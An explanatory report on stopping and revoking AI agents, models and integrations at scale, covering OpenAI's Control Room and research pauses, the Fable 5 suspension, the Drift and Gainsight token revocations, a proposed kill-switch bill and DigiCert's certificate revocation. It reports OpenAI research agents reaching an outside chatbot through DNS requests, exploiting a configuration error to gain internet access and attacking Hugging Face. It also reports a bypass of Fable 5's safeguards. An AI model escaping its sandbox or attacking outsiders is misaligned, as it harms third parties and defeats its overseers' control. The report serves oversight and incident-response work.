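*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) uses a similar example to show why none of the usual signs proves that an agent's work has stopped.

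| What the operator sees | What may still happen |
|---|---|
| The service accepts the cancellation | The underlying work finishes anyway, or a sub-agent continues it |
| The agent's program exits | A scheduled job or another company's server carries on |
| The issuer withdraws the credential | A credential derived from it still works, or a service completes a request it had already accepted |
| Each service reports an empty queue | A message between two services arrives a moment later |

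Zhu and Wang add a fence, a check that a service makes just before an action becomes final. In the example, the supplier's system would check that the purchasing agent still had authority before completing the purchase. In their tests, an action already under way still went through when the operator only cancelled the task, or when the operator blocked new grants of authority but the service had no fence. With the fence in place, the service rejected the action, including after a restart and when an out-of-date copy of the program tried again. All 17 test cases came out as they had predicted. The tests involved no real outside provider, and if a supplier offered neither a fence nor a reliable report of unfinished work, the operator would be unable to tell whether the agent's work had stopped.

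A fence may also need to let some work finish. The purchasing agent's credential allows it up to 60 seconds to complete a payment, so the bank would have to refuse new payments but let one already under way finish within its 60 seconds.

Shared sub-agents need more care. Suppose a translation agent works for both the purchasing agent and a customer-service agent that the order doesn't cover. Stopping every descendant of the purchasing agent would interrupt the customer-service work, but leaving the translator running might let it finish a faulty purchase. In Zhu and Wang's protocol, the translator can continue only after its work switches explicitly to the customer-service agent's authority, and services reject anything that still depends on the purchasing agent's authority. If the translator runs on S 1.8 with T 3.1, it matches the revocation rule and should stop anyway.

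The protocol also matches every message sent between services with a record of what happened to it. It reports that the work has stopped, that some is still active, or that there isn't enough evidence to tell, and it never counts a timeout as success. For a group order, an operator could report how many of its agents are in each of these states, because a single "revocation complete" would hide the agents whose status is uncertain.

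Operators can look for these gaps before an incident. Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, suggests giving a test agent several harmless simulated changes to make, including a pending vendor notice and a queued account update, then withdrawing its permission halfway through. Staff then check independently whether the queued actions and delegated tasks stopped. Running the same drill on a hundred agents at once would also show whether the status list and the gateways can handle a group revocation.

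### Stopping agents at the model

An order can also cut agents off from the model they run on. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system that tracks the company's research workloads and can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

In OpenAI's Control Room, researchers register each job, such as a training run or an evaluation, and get an identifier that goes with every request to a model. Before answering a request, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether someone has stopped the job. If so, it refuses all the job's requests, whichever model or server they go to, while other jobs continue. According to Clubic's *OpenAI dévoile Control Room pour surveiller ses tests d’IA*, OpenAI put the check in this software because researchers constantly change their experiment code, while only a few pieces of software run the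 models. A stop order applies to a whole job, so it can stop every agent that a researcher launched under that job. To stop every agent with one scaffold version, someone would first have to find all the jobs that used it.

The 35 seconds come from a cache of recent permissions, which OpenAI says it is working to eliminate. If a job runs 1,200 agents that each call the model every five seconds, they could make up to 8,400 more calls in that time. The 35-second limit doesn't include the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training used DNS requests, which normally look up internet addresses, to reach an outside chatbot. Clubic reports that an alert reached staff within 15 minutes but that they took two and a half hours to stop the experiment. Control Room would have shortened only whatever part of that delay came from carrying out the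 stop. In severe cases, OpenAI now lets the AI model that monitors training stop a job without waiting for a person.

Control Room doesn't cover ChatGPT or OpenAI's API, which have separate shutdown mechanisms, so the 35-second figure doesn't apply to customers' agents. In a research job, it stops new output from the model, but the underlying process may continue, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. A script that an agent has already written could keep running and using the agent's credentials, so responders would still need to withdraw them. No independent organisation has published a test of the system, and OpenAI hasn't reported how often it has used Control Room or how many of those stops were false alarms.

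If Control Room fails, the software refuses every request it covers until service returns. At launch this policy applied to research on OpenAI's most advanced models, and the company planned to extend it to the rest within days. The policy makes sense in research, where an outage mainly delays experiments. For agents that book hospital transport or process payments, a fault in the control system would cause an outage for everyone.

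### Repair and trial restart

The practices from NIST, NSA and CISA cover recovery as well as shutdown. They are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but may also apply to companies that deploy them. The document uses the Trump administration's term for AI, "super intelligence", as MeriTalk explains.

The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* says operators should automatically shut down the affected runs, pause similar agents and investigate whether those agents were involved or had the same control failures. The definitions in NIST, NSA and CISA's document don't explain what makes agents similar. Their definition of a control incident also excludes actions caused by prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in what an agent reads), because the agencies count those actions as instructed. It therefore wouldn't cover agents hijacked by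 a malicious email, although pausing other agents that could read the email would be just as useful. An operator can settle both points in its own control policy, for example by treating agents as similar if they share the suspected component.

The recovery steps start with rebuilding from versions the operator has verified, including the model's weights, the scaffold, the container images and the tool settings. Operators should also close any routes an agent left open for itself, such as hidden communication channels. Before restarting, they should confirm that monitoring, logging, permission limits and shutdown mechanisms work, and that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. They should then record the decision to restart and the risk they accept. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that work should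 resume only if senior leadership is satisfied with the level of risk.

Scaffold S 1.9 fixes the fault in the purchasing agents by no longer resending a message when T 3.1 is slow to confirm delivery. Engineers should test it with a deliberately slowed connector, because a day of normal traffic might never trigger the fault. If 300 independent slow deliveries produce no duplicate, they can be 95% confident that the fault occurs in fewer than about 1% of such deliveries (0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05). Getting that figure below 0.1% would take about 3,000 deliveries without a duplicate.

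Each operator then installs S 1.9 and gives the issuer fresh evidence, such as an attestation from the agent's machine. The issuer shouldn't readmit all 20,000 agents just because the repair worked on a test machine, since some operators may not have installed it yet.

### Returning in stages

How the issuer lifts the order depends on the method used to carry it out. With listing, the issuer changes each repaired agent's status back to valid, and verifiers accept the agent after they next refresh their copies. With matching, the rule can stay in force, because an agent whose credential now names S 1.9 no longer matches it. The issuer can withdraw the rule once hardly any agents still use S 1.8. With non-renewal, the issuer resumes issuing credentials to agents that show they have been repaired.

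A suspension usually saves the issuer from replacing credentials, unless they expire before it is lifted. After a two-hour suspension, every agent with a one-hour token needs a new one. The issuer can then demand fresh evidence from each agent before replacing its token.

Two orders may also cover the same agent. Suppose the issuer suspended the purchasing agent both because its scaffold is faulty and because someone stole the retailer's account. The agent's entry on the status list shows only that it is suspended. If the engineer who lifts the scaffold order resets every matching entry, the agent becomes active again while the thief may still control it. The issuer needs a separate record of which orders apply to each agent, and should restore an agent only when none remain.

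Readmitting agents in stages limits the damage if the repair fails. The issuer might readmit 200 agents, then 2,000, then all 20,000. If S 1.9 still produced duplicates at the old rate, the first 200 agents would send 100 an hour, compared with 10,000 from the whole group. The 200 should include agents from different operators and with different models, since a fault might survive in only one combination of operator and model. Because each agent used to send a duplicate every two hours, a few hours without any would be good evidence that the repair works, provided the mail service had been slow again during that time.

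Staging also spreads the load. Agents suspended for several hours may have a backlog of orders to send, and 20,000 backlogs arriving together could slow the mail service. A slow mail service set off the original fault, so any agent mistakenly reinstated with S 1.8 would then start sending duplicates again.

An operator can also return permissions in stages. OpenAI did something similar after one of its research models exploited a configuration error in September 2026 and gained limited internet access. The company paused training of its most capable models, then resumed it on 1 October with the models disconnected from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. The purchasing agent could first draft orders for a person to send, then send its own, and get its payment credential back last.

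The retailer has to find out what happened to the work that the suspension interrupted before it sends anything. The agent's memory may show the purchase of the 40 chairs as unfinished even though the supplier completed it. If the agent restarts from that memory without checking the supplier's records, it will order the chairs again, even with the repaired scaffold.

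## What happened when AI models and software integrations were withdrawn for everyone?

Companies have withdrawn whole models and integrations several times since August 2025. In most cases they stopped everything under one product name or from one publisher, because they had not recorded any more specific attribute.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, it received a US government directive that put both models under export control. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive barred all foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg Government's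 *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

The law firm Steptoe explains why nationality mattered in the order. Providing a controlled technology to a foreign national abroad is an export that needs a federal licence. Giving a foreign national access inside the United States is also treated as an export to that person's home country, called a "deemed export". To keep the models available to everyone, Anthropic would have needed licences covering all the foreign nationals who used them.

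The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), a copy of the notice on Claude's status page, gives the time as 12:50 am on 13 June. If that is UTC, the notice appeared about three and a half hours after the order arrived. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, posted its own notice 36 minutes later. According to the copy in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), Anthropic had asked AWS to revoke access for all users in all regions, while Opus 4.8 and the other Claude models stayed available. Both times are for the announcements, so some users may have lost access earlier or later.

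A missing attribute therefore widened the shutdown. A check against the order would have been undetermined for nearly every user, and Anthropic treated them all as matches. The shutdown was collateral for every US national who lost access, because the order didn't cover them.

Recording nationality would have been harder than recording a scaffold version. A billing or network address suggests where someone is, but it doesn't show whether they are a citizen. Agents make this harder because the retailer's purchasing agent has no nationality, and the company operating it may have staff of several nationalities. An issuer would have to know who can give the agent instructions or read its output. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality.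 Steptoe adds that global firms might have to decide which staff may use which tools by citizenship instead of by role.

Anthropic could partly restore access using a coarser attribute, the user's organisation. On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. Anthropic had released the model to only a small number of partners, so it could restore their access by name. It didn't explain in its post how those organisations were to treat their foreign employees.

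### The reported bypass and Anthropic's reply

Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the national security concern. The company later traced the order to the report in which Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Steptoe, citing the news site Axios, says that Amazon warned the White House and that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials. Support for the order came from both parties. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, called the models' reach into federal and financial systems "very concerning".

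Anthropic replied that the reported technique exposed nothing special, since less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities in its tests. All eight other models it tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including the older Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in getting its models back, so an independent replication would be stronger evidence. But if the results are right, the suspension did little about the reported behaviour, because Opus 4.8, the fallback customers were most likely to choose, could do the same things.

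These tests don't address a different worry the government may have had, that someone who gets past Fable 5's safeguards on a minor task might later get past them on a dangerous one. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model. However, Anthropic says that its own staff, government testers and outside organisations together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the launch, and none found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities.

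The scope of the order also fits a worry about the underlying model better than it fits the Amazon report. A bypass of Fable's safeguards is no reason to stop Mythos 5, whose users already had fewer safeguards. If the bypass was the only concern, the order should have covered only Fable 5 with its launch safeguards. The eventual repair changed those safeguards by adding a new classifier.

Steptoe also quotes objections from outside critics. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the across-the-board restriction "highly questionable", and security experts led by Alex Stamos argued in an open letter that the order had taken the best models away from defenders. Anthropic has since proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, scoring each jailbreak on how much capability it adds, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to turn into an attack and how easy it is to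 find. By Anthropic's own tests, the Amazon technique would score low on added capability, but the scale needs an outside check because the companies it would apply to drafted it.

### The return of Fable 5, and what customers lost

The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension, and then to AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an account from DeepLearning.AI, says that no government intervention had previously led to the suspension of general access to a model.

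Within days, some users complained that the restored model refused basic biology questions and restricted more coding tasks. An operator who had tested an agent on the June version therefore had reason to test the agent again.

Neither Anthropic's two posts nor the AWS notice gives the number of agents stopped, tasks interrupted or customers who switched to another model. Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to "hundreds of millions of people", but did not say how many relied on it. The effect on an agent would have depended on its scaffold. If the operator had configured Opus 4.8 as a fallback, the agent could have carried on with somewhat weaker results. If the scaffold named only Fable 5, its calls would have failed until someone changed the setting, and the notice appeared on a Friday evening in the eastern United States.

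Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few operators could have built much around it. The same order against a model that had been in use for a year would probably have interrupted far more work. Steptoe advises its readers not to let anything critical depend on a single tool or model.

### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Withdrawing an integration involves credentials, so it is closer to the group orders described so far. Drift is a Salesloft chatbot that companies put on their websites. It connects to other services, including Salesforce, where many companies keep sales and customer records. Each customer's connection uses OAuth tokens that let Drift read and write that customer's data.

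According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an attacker got into Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, then into Drift's systems on AWS, and took the tokens stored there. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attacker used the tokens from 8 August until at least 18 August to export data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active token that connected Drift to Salesforce.

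The companies revoked all of the app's tokens, so they didn't have to work out which ones the attacker held. They acted fast, and Salesloft announced the security issue and the revocation in the same notice, but the last known theft was already two days old. Revocation could prevent further theft with those tokens but could not undo the previous ten days of theft. Any other credentials in the stolen records also remained valid. The attacker searched those records for passwords, AWS keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service, and each customer had to find and replace its own exposed credentials.

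The rule was also too narrow, because the 20 August order covered only Drift's connection to Salesforce. Salesloft had first told customers that the incident affected only those who used that connection. On 28 August Google's investigators confirmed that the attacker had also taken tokens for Drift Email and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then revoked those tokens, which had apparently stayed valid for eight days after the order.

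According to Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025), the company disabled the connection between Drift and Salesforce at 04:09 UTC that day. Drift's existing tokens had been revoked eight days earlier, on 20 August, but customers' administrators could still log in again and get new ones. By 19:16 UTC Salesforce had also disabled the connections of all other apps from Salesloft, Drift's publisher.

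Salesloft could cancel its customers' OAuth tokens centrally by changing the keys that its own software used, but customers who had connected Drift to other services with API keys had to revoke each key themselves at the connected service. Salesloft could therefore withdraw only some of the Drift integrations as a group.

On 26 August, Salesforce wrote that the attacker may have accessed data from "a small number" of customers' accounts. A week later, Palo Alto Networks' *Salesforce-Connected Third-Party Drift Application Incident Response* (2025) put the number of victims at hundreds of organisations, including Palo Alto Networks itself, which had lost mostly business contact details and basic support records. Neither company gives the number of customers whose tokens were revoked. That number must have been larger than the number of victims, because it included customers whose data the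 attacker never touched.

### What the disconnection of Salesloft interrupted

Salesloft's main product, which sales teams use to plan and record their calls and emails, lost its Salesforce connection for just under ten days. Mandiant, the security firm that investigated for Salesloft, found limited reconnaissance there but no evidence of compromise, so for this product the disconnection was a collateral shutdown. Clari/Salesloft published lists of what stopped and what didn't:

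| Stopped | Kept working |
|---|---|
| Logging sales activity in Salesforce | Calls, emails and meeting bookings |
| Importing records from Salesforce | Importing records from files and other services |
| Copying changes between the two systems | Recording and analysing calls |
| Automation that depended on Salesforce fields | Automation triggered by emails and meetings |
| Deal tracking and forecasts | Salesloft's AI agents, on older data |

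The AI agents researched companies and people, identified buyers and personalised emails. They kept working from the data Salesloft had last copied from Salesforce. Sales teams could therefore keep working, but an agent could have written to someone whose record a colleague had since changed in Salesforce. If responders cut an agent off from a data source without stopping the agent, they should tell its users how old its data is.

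Salesforce reconnected the Salesloft platform on 7 September, after Mandiant validated the repairs. Salesloft's staff then had to contact each customer and reconcile the two sets of records before turning that customer's connection back on.

Drift was still disconnected from Salesforce at that point. Salesloft had taken the whole product offline on 5 September, which removed the chatbot from customers' websites. It brought Drift back on 16 September with some integrations still missing. Mandiant's final summary dates the intrusion from 22 March to 5 September, so revoking the Salesforce tokens on 20 August may not have ended the attacker's access to Drift's own systems.

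### Gainsight, November 2025

Three months later Salesforce applied the publisher-wide rule from the start to Gainsight, which sells software for managing relations with existing customers. Gainsight's status log, *Salesforce Connection Restoration* (2025), shows that the company began investigating reports of failed connections at 03:53 UTC on 20 November. Forty minutes later it found that Salesforce had revoked its access. The log suggests that Salesforce had not warned Gainsight's operations staff.

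Salesforce detected calls through the Gainsight app from network addresses that weren't on the approved list, according to *Salesforce*, a Gainsight customer notice (Krempges, 2025). Salesforce then revoked all active tokens for every app that Gainsight published and removed the apps from its marketplace, according to its advisory, quoted in ITPro's *Salesforce customers face second third-party incident this year with Gainsight breach*. *Cybersecurity Alert*, from FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms, dates the unauthorised access from 23 October to 19 November. The revocation therefore came about four weeks after the first known access and within about a day of the last.

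The number of reported victims rose quickly. Krempges knew of three affected organisations on 20 November. Briefly's *Gainsight Expands Impacted Customer List Following Salesforce Security Alert* reports that Salesforce's list was longer by the next day, though Gainsight's chief executive said he knew of only a handful of customers whose data had been affected. The hacking group ShinyHunters claimed hundreds, according to FINRA. Briefly's *Salesforce data once again leaked via third-party application* repeats a press report that Google's threat analysts counted more than 200 possibly affected Salesforce accounts. These numbers measure different things, and the two largest come from the attackers and from second-hand reporting. The three cases confirmed by 20 November were thin evidence for disconnecting every customer, but an outsider's use of the app's credentials was stronger evidence.

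Other companies also cut off Gainsight after Salesforce did. HubSpot removed the Gainsight app from its marketplace although nobody had seen suspicious activity there, and Zendesk's connector lost its access as a precaution. Within Gainsight, features that needed live Salesforce data failed, and customers could no longer open Gainsight from inside Salesforce. The connection for Gainsight PX, a separate product, was also shut off as a precaution. Pingoru's *Gainsight PX incident* (2025) reports that Gainsight told PX customers it could replay the missed events later. This shutdown should therefore have delayed their data without losing it.

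Salesforce hindered the investigation by deleting the tokens. Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, quotes a criticism that this also deleted the records showing which employees had granted Gainsight access, and that customers needed those records to begin investigating. Marking the tokens as revoked but keeping their entries would have stopped the attacker just as well.

The integrations came back slowly and in stages. Mandiant and a second security firm, CrowdStrike, had finished their investigations by 8 December. Salesforce approved the main product's connection on 10 December, 20 days after the revocation, and customers then had to authorise it again. HubSpot's connector returned on 18 December and a new version of Zendesk's on 25 December. The last of Gainsight's required Salesforce packages became available on 7 January, 48 days after the revocation.

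During the repair, Gainsight used a narrower rule of its own. On 4 December it deactivated connections to Amazon's S3 storage for customers who had last changed their access keys before January 2025. It could single out these customers because it knew when each had last changed its key. It could give about 13 hours' notice because the shutdown was preventive, whereas notice in November would have helped the attacker.

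Withdrawing an entire app has since become Salesforce's usual response. In June 2026, Salesforce disconnected an app from another company, Klue, after similar unusual activity (Salesforce, 2026).

### OpenAI's research pauses, summer and autumn 2026

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused several overlapping groups of workloads. These pauses show how a class-wide stop can work inside one company that runs the models, writes the rules and bears the consequences.

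OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes an immediate pause on running frontier models in research clusters if the run could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. The pause was based on the kind of model, where it ran and what it could do, not on which agents had attacked or which model they used, so it also covered runs that had done nothing wrong but had the same means of causing harm. OpenAI soon restored a limited, more secure way to execute code, then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could resume.

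OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. The company used the time to strengthen the security of its research systems, test them with simulated attacks, and extend its monitoring. When it announced the pause on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

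OpenAI also paused some internal work on Astra, a model then in development that had taken no part in the Hugging Face attack. On 7 August it determined that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, so it stopped any internal work on the model that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements. The paused workloads were grouped by a missing safeguard, so each could leave the group by moving to an environment that met the requirements. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first.

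Much of OpenAI's work continued during the pause. Some Astra training and evaluations already met the new standard, and smaller-scale training continued so that researchers could check the models' behaviour. The pause on tool use applied to research clusters, so it didn't cover customers' agents. Axios noted in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that OpenAI was pausing some work but, like Anthropic, was not stopping. OpenAI later described the two weeks as a pause of "certain frontier training".

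OpenAI says the new security requirements brought "great cost and delays" but doesn't say how many jobs were paused or how many researcher hours were lost. It says the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the model use it monitors. When the monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

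In September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again and resumed it on 1 October, as The Insider reported.

### The withdrawals compared

| Case | Attribute used | Evidence at the time | Time to stop | Who was caught | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Model name; the order itself named nationality | One reported bypass of Fable's safeguards | About 3.5 hours from order to public notice | All users; no count of agents | 14 days for some US organisations (Mythos 5); 19 days for Fable 5 |
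| Drift's Salesforce tokens | App | Unusual activity through the app | Same notice as detection; 12 days after the first known theft | Every customer that had connected Drift to Salesforce | New tokens available at once, until the wider stop of 28 August |
| All Salesloft apps | Publisher | Theft through Drift, none found through the other apps | Within about 15 hours of the Drift disconnection | Every customer that had connected a Salesloft app to Salesforce | Just under 10 days, except for Drift |
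| Gainsight apps | Publisher | Calls from unapproved addresses; three known victims | About 4 weeks after the first known access | Every customer that had connected a Gainsight app to Salesforce | 20 days for the main product; 48 for the last package |
| OpenAI's tool-using research runs | Frontier model, research cluster, and code execution or internet tools | An attack by OpenAI's own agents | "Immediately", with no time given | Research workloads; no count | One workload at a time |
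| OpenAI's reinforcement learning | Latest models intended for deployment | The same attack, and early signs of Astra's abilities | Not published | Training runs; no count | Two weeks; the largest planned run took longer |

The stopping times can't be ranked because they have different starting points. Anthropic's 3.5 hours began with an order, while Gainsight's four weeks include the time before anyone noticed the intruder. Even if responders had eliminated every technical delay, the attackers would still have had most of their time with the data.

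Restoring access took far longer than withdrawing it in every case where both times are recorded. Fable 5 was unavailable for about 130 times as long as Anthropic took to announce the suspension. This was partly because the companies that wanted access back couldn't restore it alone. Anthropic needed the Commerce Department, while Salesloft and Gainsight each needed outside investigators and then Salesforce. An operator planning for a group suspension should expect to work without the model or connector for weeks, even if the order takes effect in hours.

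### Withdrawing a model and revoking credentials

Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 left in place any access agents had to banks, mail services or code repositories. Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens without turning off any model.

| | Withdrawing the model | Revoking the agents' credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | The model's provider and the clouds that resell it | The issuers, and the services that check the credentials |
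| What stops | New output from that model | Access to the services concerned |
| What can continue | The agent, on another model and with all its permissions | The model and any work that needs no credential |
| Stolen tokens | Still work | Stop working |
| People who only chat with the model | Lose it | Notice nothing |

Suppose the provider withdraws M 4.2. The purchasing agent switches to its fallback model, M 3.9, and keeps paying invoices with the same credentials. If the fault was in M 4.2, that is a good result. If the fault was in the scaffold, the agent still sends its purchase orders twice. If an attacker has planted instructions in the agent's memory, M 3.9 may follow them too.

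Withdrawing a model would not have stopped the Drift theft either. The traces that Larsen and colleagues list include the names of ordinary Python tools, so the attacker could use the stolen tokens from simple scripts without an AI model.

A provider can withdraw a hosted model from every agent without a registry of agents, because every request passes through the provider or one of a few cloud companies. This helps explain how Anthropic could stop a model worldwide in an evening. But the provider can exempt only the users it can identify. It might exempt hospitals if it had a record of which accounts were theirs, but it usually couldn't exempt agents with a repaired scaffold, because it doesn't see which scaffold is making the request.

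### Laws that act on whole models

The US government used export controls against Fable 5, although those controls exist to limit who receives a technology, not to repair it. Anthropic said governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts.

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose AI model (one that can perform a wide range of tasks) restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can first open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce that risk, the Commission can make them binding instead. A provider that doesn't comply with a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. As adopted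 in 2024, the Act allowed the Commission to use these powers from 2 August 2026.

Under the Act, withdrawing an AI system means keeping one in the supply chain from reaching the market, and recalling one means taking it back from deployers or disabling it. A provider whose model runs only on its own servers can do both by shutting off access. If the weights were openly released, the provider can withdraw the download but can't recall copies already downloaded.

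In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill in July 2026 that would create a comparable power. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (Lieu, 2026) would have the Secretary of Homeland Security require large AI companies to maintain the ability to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access and shut the system down. Companies would also have to be able to suspend a single account, user or pattern of use. As introduced, the bill covers systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, at companies that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

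The Secretary could order such a stop only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. These incidents include a system interfering with an instruction to shut it down, hiding its actions from monitoring, escaping its developer's control, or behaving in an unintended way that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and logs, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Ignoring an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court.

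Under the bill's wording, the Amazon report about Fable 5 would probably not have justified an order, because it described a way around the safeguards but no resulting damage. The Hugging Face attack is harder to classify because the bill excludes incidents during structured testing, and OpenAI's agents were taking a test but attacked a company outside it.

Under the bill, the Secretary would also consider milder measures, such as slowing a system down, disabling one capability, or moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary would also weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. Moving agents from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 would have been one such milder measure. All the listed measures apply to the AI company's own system, so the bill would give the Secretary no power over credentials that agents hold at other companies.

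In August 2026 Lieu said Congress needed to pass the bill that year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). It had not become law when IT Brew covered it in the autumn. A Senate proposal announced in September would add a separate "emergency button". Jason Rebholz, who runs the agent-security company Evoke Security, told IT Brew that a universal switch is "near impossible to implement today" because people can choose from so many models and agents. He recommends that IT teams control the agents they run and keep outside agents out of their systems.

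## What do mass revocations of certificates, identity cards and aircraft software show?

The companies that withdrew AI models and integrations published few counts of what they stopped, but fuller records exist for some older technologies. Issuers and regulators have acted against whole classes of web certificates, identity cards, boot programs and flight computers because the members of each class shared a defect.

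### DigiCert's missing underscore, July 2024

Browsers verify a website's identity using a certificate issued by a certificate authority, such as DigiCert. Before issuing it, the authority must check that the applicant controls the site's domain name. It can give the applicant a random value to publish in the domain's DNS records, where browsers look up the site's address. In one version of the check, the random value becomes the name of a new subdomain, and industry rules require an underscore before the value.

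According to DigiCert (2024), a redesign of its systems that began in August 2019 left out the underscore on one path. In June 2024, engineers simplifying that code fixed the error without noticing it. Certificates issued before then still relied on the faulty check. In the company's public incident report, Rowley counts 83,267 of them, belonging to 6,807 customers.

DigiCert told customers the risk was negligible because a long random value would almost never match a real subdomain. A commenter on the incident report replied that this misunderstood the purpose of the underscore. Some services let anyone register a subdomain under a domain the service owns, but block names that start with an underscore. When DigiCert's random value lacked the underscore, a user could register it as a subdomain, pass the check and get a certificate for the service's own domain.

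The industry's rules gave DigiCert 24 hours to revoke the certificates. Most of the following timeline comes from *DigiCert* (Rowley, 2024), a second report about why the company missed that deadline. The notice offering delays comes from the company's status page (DigiCert, 2024).

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 July, 02:17 | DigiCert reports the fault publicly |
| 29 July, 22:36 | It has a list of affected certificates and tells customers they have 24 hours |
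| 30 July, 19:01 | A US court forbids it to revoke one customer's certificates |
| 30 July, 22:19 | It offers delays to customers with "exceptional circumstances" |
| 1 August | It gives up sorting the requests and delays revocation for everyone who hasn't finished replacing certificates |
| 3 August, 19:30 | It revokes the remaining web certificates |

DigiCert took about 20 hours to produce the list and notify customers, but it needed only about an hour and a half to revoke that many certificates. It later said getting a complete list was the biggest bottleneck early in an incident. The company trained more staff to search its records, set them a target of six hours and began testing them without warning.

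The list also included certificates that didn't need to be revoked, because DigiCert had recorded which certificates used this type of DNS check but not whether the random value had an underscore. Some customers had used the underscore, and DigiCert doesn't know how many of their certificates it revoked.

Replacing the certificates was harder than revoking them. Some customers thought the warning email was phishing, and others said they never received it. Most had no automated way to replace certificates, so staff had to request and install new ones by hand. heise online's *DigiCert* reports that a large German telecommunications company added Saturday shifts to replace several thousand certificates. In the United States, CISA's *DigiCert Certificate Revocations* (2024) warned that websites and services might be temporarily disrupted, but didn't estimate how many.

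### The court order and the requests for delay

Alegeus Technologies, the customer that went to court, runs websites for employees' health benefits. It argued that revocation would keep people from their healthcare accounts and harm millions of consumers, while a seven-day delay would cost DigiCert nothing. *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025), a presentation to the CA/Browser Forum, the association of certificate authorities and browser makers, summarises these arguments. It responds that customers must accept the authority's right to revoke at once when the rules require it, and that the court hadn't seen all the contract documents.

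The court ruled without hearing from DigiCert. DigiCert's lawyers say the court granted the order about an hour after Alegeus filed its request. DigiCert then helped Alegeus replace its certificates, revoked the old ones, and joined Alegeus in asking the court to lift the order. The court lifted it on 3 August.

The order covered 72 certificates, less than 0.1% of the total. Most of the delay arose because DigiCert couldn't tell which of its other customers had a good reason to need more time. The company had planned to refuse all requests for a delay, so it hadn't been recording or assessing the reasons customers gave. Once customers heard that delays were possible, about 500 asked for one. Some ran telecommunications networks or healthcare services that DigiCert believed would be seriously interrupted, but it didn't have time to separate them from customers who were just unprepared.

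Another commenter argued that DigiCert should have revoked everything first and told customers afterwards. That would have avoided the court case and the requests, but would have cut off the healthcare and telecommunications services.

The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC-089* (2025), which no member voted against, requires authorities that issue web certificates to keep a mass revocation plan and test it every year. The plan must set out what triggers it, who does what and how the authority will reach its customers.

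A member of Google's Chrome team suggested a way to avoid some mass revocations. If a certificate authority checked each domain by three independent methods and later found a flaw in one, the other two checks would still support the certificate. Issuers of agent credentials could do something similar. If an issuer confirmed an agent's scaffold version through both hardware attestation and an independent inspection, and the attestation software turned out to be flawed, the inspection would still support the record.

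### Estonian identity cards, 2017

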